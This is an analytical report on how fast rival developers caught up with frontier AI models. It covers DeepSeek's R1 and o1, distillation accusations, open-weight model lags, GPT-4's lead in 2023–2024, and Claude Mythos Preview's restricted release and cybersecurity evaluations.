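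OpenAI kept the algorithm, the training problems and the size of the models secret. It also showed users only summaries of the raw chains of thought, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Rivals knew the general approach and that it kept working at larger scale, but they didn't know the details needed to reproduce it.

DeepSeek gave its base model, DeepSeek-V3, problems with answers that a computer could check, such as maths questions and programming tasks. The model made several attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded the correct ones. This worked, and it was simpler than the methods many outside researchers had guessed were behind o1. They thought o1 depended on a search through possible reasoning steps, or on a second model that graded each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well at scale.

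The algorithm, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the correct attempts and less like the wrong ones. GRPO saves computing power because it doesn't need the second large model that older methods usually used to estimate how good each attempt was. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out.

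If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a base model that can already succeed occasionally. A follower without one could have known every detail of the method and still gained little from it.

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero using reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, rose from 16% to 71% during training, and it learned to write longer chains of thought without any examples. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 good reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, retrained the base model on all of them and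 finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 80% on the 2024 AIME.

DeepSeek put an early version of R1 online on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. It released R1's weights and a paper describing the method on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. The January release contributed to a sharp fall in technology shares. Epoch AI scored R1 at 139.7, above o1-preview at 135.9 but below the full version of o1 at 142.7. OpenAI had made the full version available to developers 34 days before R1's release, and had also already announced o1's successor, o3.

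The time it took to catch up depends on which OpenAI model is the target. R1 passed o1-preview just over four months after its release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that R1 was well behind o1 on its own set of tests, and that an open-weight model closed the gap only in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. Neither figure includes the time between OpenAI discovering the method and announcing it.

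Rivals with more computing power may have understood the method sooner. Epoch AI reports a second-hand account that Anthropic reproduced it within about two weeks of the announcement. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out more than five months after o1-preview. If the account is right, most of that time went into turning a working method into a product.

### What distillation can do

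Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to each possible next word, but training on the teacher's answers alone also works. A leading developer can hide those probabilities and its model's raw chains of thought, and it can close suspicious accounts, but it has to show customers the answers they pay for. A rival that trains on those answers still needs a good base model, well-chosen prompts and enough computing power.

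DeepSeek's experiments show how much distillation can improve a model. The company trained smaller models on the 800,000 examples it had produced for R1, about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words). After this training, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on the AIME. The same model scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

Distillation works less well when the student is much smaller than the teacher. After distillation from R1, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model scored 56% on the AIME, and its 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29%. On a test of graduate-level science, the smaller model scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1.

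From these and similar results, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower reach broad, near-frontier capability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Copying answers is also unlikely to be enough for reasoning across many kinds of task, so followers still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

### The accusations of 2026

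In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax allegedly generated at least 10 million. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure suggested by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, 10 million exchanges would contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

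In a letter to US lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported on a longer period. According to a news report on the website of the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and accused seven Chinese developers in all. The two periods overlap, so the figures for Alibaba can't be added together.

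In a joint advisory the same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the stronger claim that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' development strategies. They also alleged that DeepSeek had used it to train V3 and R1. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the three accused in February had responded by the time it published, and Alibaba did not answer questions from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick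 away the ladder". In 2025, DeepSeek had told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though its base model's training data included AI-generated text from the web.

Some researchers outside these companies doubt the stronger claims. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several experts objected when US officials accused Moonshot of copying to build its Kimi K3 model. They said there was no evidence and pointed to the model's technical innovations. The investment firm Sequoia Capital takes a middle position in *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. It credits Chinese developers with strong researchers and base models, but argues that distillation shortens the expensive last step from a strong base model to a nearly leading one.

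The middle position fits the evidence best. Anthropic's figures suggest copying on a very large scale, but they count exchanges and don't measure how much the copying improved anyone's model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied data, as DeepSeek did with Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since it competes with these companies and wants the government to restrict them.

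### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 152.72. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025 and which scored 153.43. The best closed model before it had scored 150.48. GLM-5.2's catch-up lag is therefore 210 days, the time between the two releases.

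GLM-5.2's lag behind the best closed model is uncertain because its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 149.0 to 159.7. The best closed model passed the lower figure 313 days before GLM-5.2's release and the higher one 54 days before. This 54-to-313-day range for the lag is too wide, because some errors affect all models' scores in the same direction and cancel out in a comparison.

Epoch AI deals with this by recalculating all the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. By this lenient standard, open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. If the open-weight model's main score has to be higher than the closed model's, as in the 210-day calculation, the average is six months.

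Other tests give GLM-5.2 different lags:

| Test | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| UK government, short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| US government, overall capability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| SemiAnalysis, coding and other agent tasks | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
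| UK government, long cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |

The shortest lag comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), and the cybersecurity results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The US result comes from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues find that in each new era of AI, open-weight models take about half as long to catch up as in the one before. Catching up took 4.8 months after Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current era of AI agents. But this trend rests on only three eras, and they chose the tests and starting points themselves. Epoch AI's average lag rose slightly, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. The newest figures also differ.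 Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November is only 64 days, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October and about seven months on a visual reasoning test in September.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. This lag differs from that of open-weight models, because Meta's Llama models were among the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, and some Chinese developers keep their strongest models closed. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.19 in May 2026, slightly higher than GLM-5.2 scored four weeks later.

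### Why equal scores can hide a gap

Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because open-weight developers tune their models more heavily for public tests. CAISI has a private test called PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice AIME mathematics (public) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
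| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

The mathematics test is too easy to separate the models. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test.

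Part of the difference may arise because PortBench is harder, and harder tests can spread models further apart. Comparing the odds of success is one way to check this. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public software test and 5 times on the private one, which suggests that public scores overstate GLM-5.2's ability. The comparison with Opus 4.8 doesn't suggest this, because its odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests.

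Test scores also leave out much of what customers pay for. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests chosen by Cloutier and colleagues, but SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it. A follower may lack the computing power to serve many customers, and the leader may have a stronger, unreleased model.

### What changes when the lead is larger

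A larger lead gives followers more to learn. A release that surprises rivals is stronger evidence that its approach works, and a more capable model is a better teacher for distillation. In Gan's model, too, followers learn fastest from the leader when they are furthest behind. What the leader's staff know also becomes more valuable, so rivals have a reason to offer them more money.

However, followers may be less able to use what they learn. If the leader is ahead because its model is much larger, a small model trained on its outputs can learn only part of what it can do. If a large lead brings in more customers and investment, the leader can also buy more chips and outbid rivals for researchers.

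A developer with a large lead can more easily keep its best model from the public, because its second-best may still be good enough to sell. When developers have similar models, one that withholds its best risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Restricting release closes the main route for distillation, though rivals can still learn from the announcement and from former staff.

A lead based on a new method is likely to shrink faster than one based on computing power. OpenAI's advantage in reasoning came largely from a method, and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months with far fewer resources. Anthropic argues that if the US stopped both chip smuggling and distillation, it could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. But Anthropic is campaigning for those measures, and its estimate assumes that Chinese developers would not invent enough new methods to make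 up the difference.

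## GPT-4 and its rivals, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. No other company released a comparable model until early 2024, and then several did within about six months. GPT-4's lead is the best documented of the large leads, partly because rivals' emails and messages from these years have come out in court. Its main weakness as evidence is that rivals were already reacting to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released with a weaker model four months before GPT-4.

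### Google's earlier lead

Before GPT-4, Google was the company that others feared. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later sued it, testified in April 2026 that Google had then held all the money, computers and talent for AI. "There was no counterbalance," he said (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Sam Altman had written to Musk in May 2015 that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

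Microsoft had a similar worry four years later. In a June 2019 email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI*, chief technology officer Kevin Scott told chief executive Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about the gap between Microsoft and Google (Scott, 2019). The email became public, mostly redacted, in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

Scott had dismissed the leading labs while they competed to build game-playing systems. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Google had published the design of one such model, BERT-large, but Microsoft needed about six months to train its own version because its computing systems weren't good enough. By then Google had had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind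 in the scale of its machine learning.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month. Confino (2024) credits the email exchange with starting Microsoft's AI investment, but Nadella's reply, sent the same day, suggests he had already decided. He called the email very good, said it explained "why I want us to do this" and copied in the chief financial officer.

In both cases, a large lead brought new money into the race. Microsoft also did something the patent-race models leave out when it paid another follower to catch up instead of relying only on its own researchers. But court records are a biased sample because they come from companies that stayed in the race and became important enough to sue. A company that looked at Google in 2019 and decided not to compete would have left no such record.

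### What OpenAI released and what it withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model with GPT-3.5, with the best general language models from other developers, and with systems tuned for a single test.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best rival language model | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 86.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% | 75.2% |
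| HellaSwag (common sense) | 95.3% | 85.5% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 92.0% | 57.1% | 58.8% | 87.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0% | 48.1% | 26.2% | 65.8% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic, F1 score) | 80.9 | 64.1 | 70.8 | 88.4 |

On MMLU, GPT-4 made fewer than half as many mistakes as Google's language model, the best rival. On a simulated bar exam it scored around the top 10% of test takers, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4's mathematics score is inflated because OpenAI had put some of that test's practice questions into the training data. In programming, the nearest competitor was built on OpenAI's own GPT-3.5, so OpenAI's lead over other developers was larger than the last column shows.

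Ordinary users would have noticed a smaller difference. When OpenAI showed people pairs of answers to real users' prompts, they preferred GPT-4's answer to the one from GPT-3.5 70% of the time. They preferred it to the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer version, 61% of the time.

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training computation, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It had published the size of GPT-3, the previous generation, in 2020.

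It did publish one result that was useful to rivals. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI fitted this formula to small models, where C is the amount of training computation and a, b and c are constants:

loss = aC^b + c

Shortly after training began, OpenAI used the formula to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. This gave a competitor considering a run that would cost tens of millions of dollars better reason to think the result would be worth the money.

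### OpenAI's forecasts of acceleration

OpenAI had considered how rivals might react. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, defines acceleration risk as the danger that racing between developers lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and speeds up AI development. The report cites this risk as one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch.

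OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check these forecasts, because the company did not publish the indicators, which could have been rivals' release dates, investment or something else. It also left out the number of forecasters, their probabilities and the size of the predicted effects, so the forecasters might have expected a six-month delay to slow rivals by months or by days. OpenAI called the method experimental. The technical report credits four people with "acceleration forecasting", including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures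 Project.

The system card doesn't date the forecasts either, which matters because forecasters working before ChatGPT came out could have assumed that a quiet GPT-4 launch would leave the industry fairly calm. By March 2023 they could no longer assume that. OpenAI itself noted that recent releases had shown the limits of quiet publicity when a new capability is easy for people to use, as it was with ChatGPT.

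OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 rather than waiting a further six months, until September. It publicised the launch with a live demonstration, gave paying ChatGPT subscribers access the same day and announced several business customers. Microsoft had been even more outspoken when it launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February, with Nadella telling the audience that "the race starts today". Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4 all along, so the public had used a version of the model for five weeks before its official release.

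Rivals couldn't see OpenAI delaying its finished model for months of safety work, so the delay couldn't reassure them at the time that OpenAI was not rushing. During those months they saw OpenAI release ChatGPT without a comparable safety report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a brief in October 2023 on costly signals, which are statements or actions that hurt the sender if it does not follow through. Delaying a finished product is a signal of this kind, so a delay that rivals could see might have convinced them.

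### The alarm at Google

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) relayed a New York Times story that Google considered chatbots a "code red" threat to its search business. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said he had not used the phrase himself, though Fortune (2023) notes that he didn't deny the alarm.

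Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor, according to Quartz. Sissie Hsiao, who ran the project, remembered the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast." Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard made a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public on 21 March, one week after GPT-4's release, but the team's 100 days, counted from mid-December, would have ended at about that time regardless of GPT-4.

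There is some evidence that Google took less care as a result. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that the company planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. In April, Bloomberg reported that staff who tested Bard had asked the company not to launch it, and that the head of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard was not ready. Google said that responsible AI remained a priority. If Bloomberg's account is right, this is a clear example of a follower lowering its standards to catch up, although Google was reacting to ChatGPT.

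In spring 2023, Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which threatened a contract worth about $3 billion a year to Google. Bing had become more appealing because of its new chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, although Samsung might have been just as interested in one that ran on GPT-3.5.

On 20 April 2023, Google merged its two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had been building separate models. It said in May that the combined group was training a new model, Gemini. Google released the smaller versions on 6 December. It released the largest, Gemini Ultra, on 8 February 2024, when it also replaced Bard with the Gemini app, as Liedtke (2024) reported. Google took almost 11 months after GPT-4's release to offer the public a model of roughly the same standard.

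### Anthropic, Meta and the newcomers

Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022 and released the first public version on the same day that GPT-4 came out. Claude 2, released in July 2023, was still weaker than GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, released on 4 March 2024, slightly outscored the original GPT-4 on most of the tests for which Anthropic published results.

Anthropic's fundraising shows how a follower can use the fear of falling behind to raise money. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a document in which the company told investors that it wanted to spend $1 billion on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to get too far ahead for anyone else to catch up, so investors who believed this had a reason to invest immediately. Amazon agreed in September to invest up to $4 billion, and Google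 agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion.

Meta released its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, before GPT-4 came out. In July it released Llama 2, an open-weight model that businesses could use. In October, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, wrote to a researcher that "our goal needs to be GPT-4". With 64,000 AI chips on the way, he added, "We need to learn how to build frontier and win this race." Slashdot's *'Mistral is Peanuts For Us'* quotes the messages.

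A copyright lawsuit brought these messages to light. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta tried to license books, gave up because it was harder than expected, and trained Llama on copies from "shadow libraries", which offer books free whether or not they are under copyright. Meta had already used such books for the first Llama, so a desire to catch up with GPT-4 can't have been the original reason for using them.

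New companies kept entering while GPT-4 was ahead. Former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral AI in April 2023 and raised €105 million within about two months, before they had a product. Musk announced xAI in July, and DeepSeek started the same month. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in June.

Two developers lost their founders to larger companies more than a year after GPT-4's release. In March 2024, Inflection released a model that it said was close to GPT-4. Twelve days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Inflection's founders, and most of the staff followed. In June 2024, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, which had raised $350 million in the month GPT-4 was released. Adept said that continuing to build its own general models would have required a lot of attention to fundraising.

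Inflection left when it had almost caught up with GPT-4, whereas the discouragement effect predicts that followers will leave while the leader is far ahead. By then several companies had similar models, and the next generation was going to cost far more, so matching the leader's old model was not enough to build a business. The cost of staying in the race may have discouraged Inflection and Adept more than the size of GPT-4's lead did.

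### The call for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Musk, who had registered xAI as a company two weeks before the letter appeared. No leading developer agreed to pause.

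The letter's threshold would have affected companies differently. Anthropic and Meta were well below GPT-4's level and could have spent the six months catching up. OpenAI would have had to pause, although Altman said in April that it wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. Google, which was training Gemini by May, might have had to pause as well. When one company is far ahead, a pause set at its level restricts the leader most and gives followers a reason to support the pause. Roussel and colleagues, in whose model the laggard is the reluctant party, assume that both sides would have to slow down.

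### ChatGPT or GPT-4?

Most of the dramatic reactions came before GPT-4's official release. Google's alarm and its 100-day project date from December 2022. Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, though it had probably tried GPT-4 by then. On 1 February, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) already described a contest that might last a decade.

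ChatGPT was a small technical advance. Businesses could already buy access to similar OpenAI models, and Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, without releasing it to the public. But ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users within about two months, which revealed the demand for such a product. It therefore raised rivals' estimate of the prize while leaving them little further behind. In the contest model, that combination is the most likely to increase rivals' spending.

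Some of the spending predates both releases. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta had ordered many of its AI chips in 2022, after falling behind TikTok in recommending short videos. Meta had worked out how many chips it needed to catch up, then doubled the order in case it found another use for them. The chips it bought in response to TikTok later helped it compete with GPT-4.

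GPT-4's own effect was clearest in what rivals aimed for. Al-Dahle named it as Meta's target, and Google, Anthropic and Inflection all compared their new models with it at launch. ChatGPT probably did more to persuade companies and investors to join the race, so a further six-month delay to GPT-4 might have left rivals' budgets much the same but given them a lower target.

A later episode also suggests that even a small lead can cause alarm. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because of Google's progress (Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Google's Gemini 3 Pro was then less than three points ahead on the ECI, and OpenAI retook first place within days. OpenAI had far more customers to lose by then, which may explain the alarm better than the size of Google's lead does.

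### Why the lead lasted almost a year

In 2023, rivals lacked the computing power to train a model similar to GPT-4. Training a standard language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. The table uses this rule to calculate training compute for models whose developers published both parameter and token counts. The GPT-4 figure is an estimate by Epoch AI.

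| Model | Released | Training computation (10²⁴ operations) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 | 12% |
| Llama (65 billion parameters) | February 2023 | 0.5 | 3% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 100% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | July 2023 | 0.8 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | July 2024 | 38 | 180% |

Meta trained the first Llama in about three weeks on 2,048 chips. A run the size of GPT-4's would have taken more than two years on the same chips. Meta needed a much larger cluster, but in 2023 Nvidia could not make its new H100 chips fast enough, and buyers often waited most of a year. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 H100s.

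OpenAI's secrecy probably mattered less. In July 2023, four months after the launch, SemiAnalysis published what it said were GPT-4's size, design and training costs. If those details were accurate, rivals had a good description of the model for seven months before any of them matched it. Llama 3.1 used a simpler design than the one SemiAnalysis described, so Meta evidently didn't need to copy OpenAI's. Experience of running such a large cluster was harder to get, as Microsoft had found even with BERT, a much smaller model.

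A lack of computing power explains Google's delay less well, because Google makes its own AI chips and had plenty of them. Before 2023, it had divided its researchers and chips between two laboratories and had been reluctant to release chatbots. Its lag came largely from these choices, and once it had reversed them, it produced Gemini Ultra in less than ten months.

OpenAI itself did not beat the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index until April 2024, although in November 2023 it released GPT-4 Turbo, which was cheaper and could process much longer documents. The 352 days therefore measure how long all developers, including OpenAI, took to surpass GPT-4. OpenAI had a seven-month head start between finishing the model and releasing it, and it spent much of the next year making the model cheaper and selling it.

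### Why rivals caught up together

Six developers reached roughly GPT-4's level between February and August 2024. They reported the MMLU scores below, compared with 86.4% for the original GPT-4.

| Model | Developer | Released | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google | 8 February | 83.7% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | 26 February | 81.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March | 86.8% |
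| Inflection-2.5 | Inflection AI | 7 March | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July | 87.3% |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 13 August | 87.5% |

Google advertised a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, which it got by having the model work through each question 32 times. GPT-4 scored 87.3% with the same method but outscored Gemini Ultra with a different one.

The models that matched GPT-4 came out close together, which suggests a common cause. If each company had needed to work out a secret, one might have succeeded in mid-2023 and another in 2025. Most of these companies raised money or reorganised in the months after ChatGPT's release, then needed about a year to get chips, prepare data and train a model. Having GPT-4 as a shared target would have bunched the releases further, because a company whose model fell just short had reason to keep working, and one whose model passed it had reason to release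 at once.

GPT-4's performance was also easier to match in 2024. An H100 trains models several times faster than the chip it replaced, and better training methods were spreading as researchers published papers and changed jobs. Developers could also train on text that GPT-4 had written, which was common on the web by then.

Some of the apparent bunching comes from a limit on how high models could score on MMLU. Researchers who checked a sample of its questions in 2024 estimated that about 6.5% contained errors, so even a much better model could not have scored far above 90%. Models that scored between 85% and 88% may therefore have differed more than their scores did. But the ECI also puts Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 almost level, so the catch-up was real.

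## Claude Mythos and its rivals in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview and published its test results, but announced that it would not make the model generally available. Rivals learned of the lead at once but could not buy the model or train on its answers. By contrast, any paying ChatGPT customer could try GPT-4 on the day OpenAI released it.

### A model for selected organisations

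Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before letting them use it widely, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had not done with any earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision to withhold Mythos Preview largely to its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

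Attackers and defenders could both use Claude Mythos' hacking ability, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. About 40 organisations had access by early May, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic's written safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

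The system card compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model and with scores that OpenAI and Google had published for theirs.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Pro) | 77.8% | 57.7% | 54.2% | 53.4% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 82.0% | 75.1% | 68.5% | 65.4% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, no tools) | 56.8% | 39.8% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
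| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 94.5% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Mathematical proofs (USAMO 2026) | 97.6% | 95.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% |

Mythos Preview was 20 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in software engineering. It was almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the science test, where all four models were close to full marks. In mathematics it more than doubled Opus 4.6's score but beat GPT-5.4 by only 2.4 points. Anthropic's models had been weak in mathematics, so most of the gain over Opus 4.6 was catching up with OpenAI.

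Some of the software engineering score could come from memorization, because the test uses public code that may have been in the training data. Anthropic found signs of this, but removing the problems with the strongest signs shrank Mythos Preview's margin over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

### How large the jump was

Anthropic used its own version of the ECI to check whether its progress had sped up. It split the record of its best models at an earlier release and compared the rates of improvement before and after. The later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the release chosen. One split, at Opus 4.6, left only two models, released two months apart, to measure the later rate. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human researchers.

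That comparison covers only Anthropic's models, so it can't distinguish a jump at the frontier from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. In *How good is Mythos?*, the pseudonymous blogger pointestimate used Epoch AI's code and public test results to estimate that Mythos Preview would score about 160 to 161.5 on the public index. That score would put the model one or two months ahead of the industry's trend and five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's own. The uncertainty ranges for the industry comparison run from one month behind the trend to four and a half months ahead.

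Even this estimate may overstate how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, because pointestimate dated it from its announcement but dated other models from when the public could use them. An earlier date makes a model look further ahead.

The sharpest disagreement concerns cybersecurity. pointestimate put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the trend and judged it tied with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measured exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five.

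The two analyses partly tested different versions of the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. Glasswing's members received a version as strong as the newer one, while pointestimate had only the earlier results.

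The analyses also disagree about CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, which pointestimate considered the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI considered the test essentially saturated, meaning that a much better model could not have scored much higher. Newer, harder tests did separate the two models.

Epoch AI has the better case on exploit development because it used harder tests and the version of the model that customers received. Its range still includes a lead of only three months over the trend. Its finding is also compatible with the estimate that Mythos Preview was one or two months ahead in general capability, since a model can be further ahead in one skill than in others.

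Epoch AI found the evidence for Mythos Preview's advantage less clear in finding software flaws than in exploiting them. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and thought Mythos Preview's advantage was mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

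AISI's simulations also lacked active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once inside them, but not whether it could break into a well-defended one.

### How Anthropic used the time

Anthropic expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, and planned to use that time to develop safeguards for a public version.

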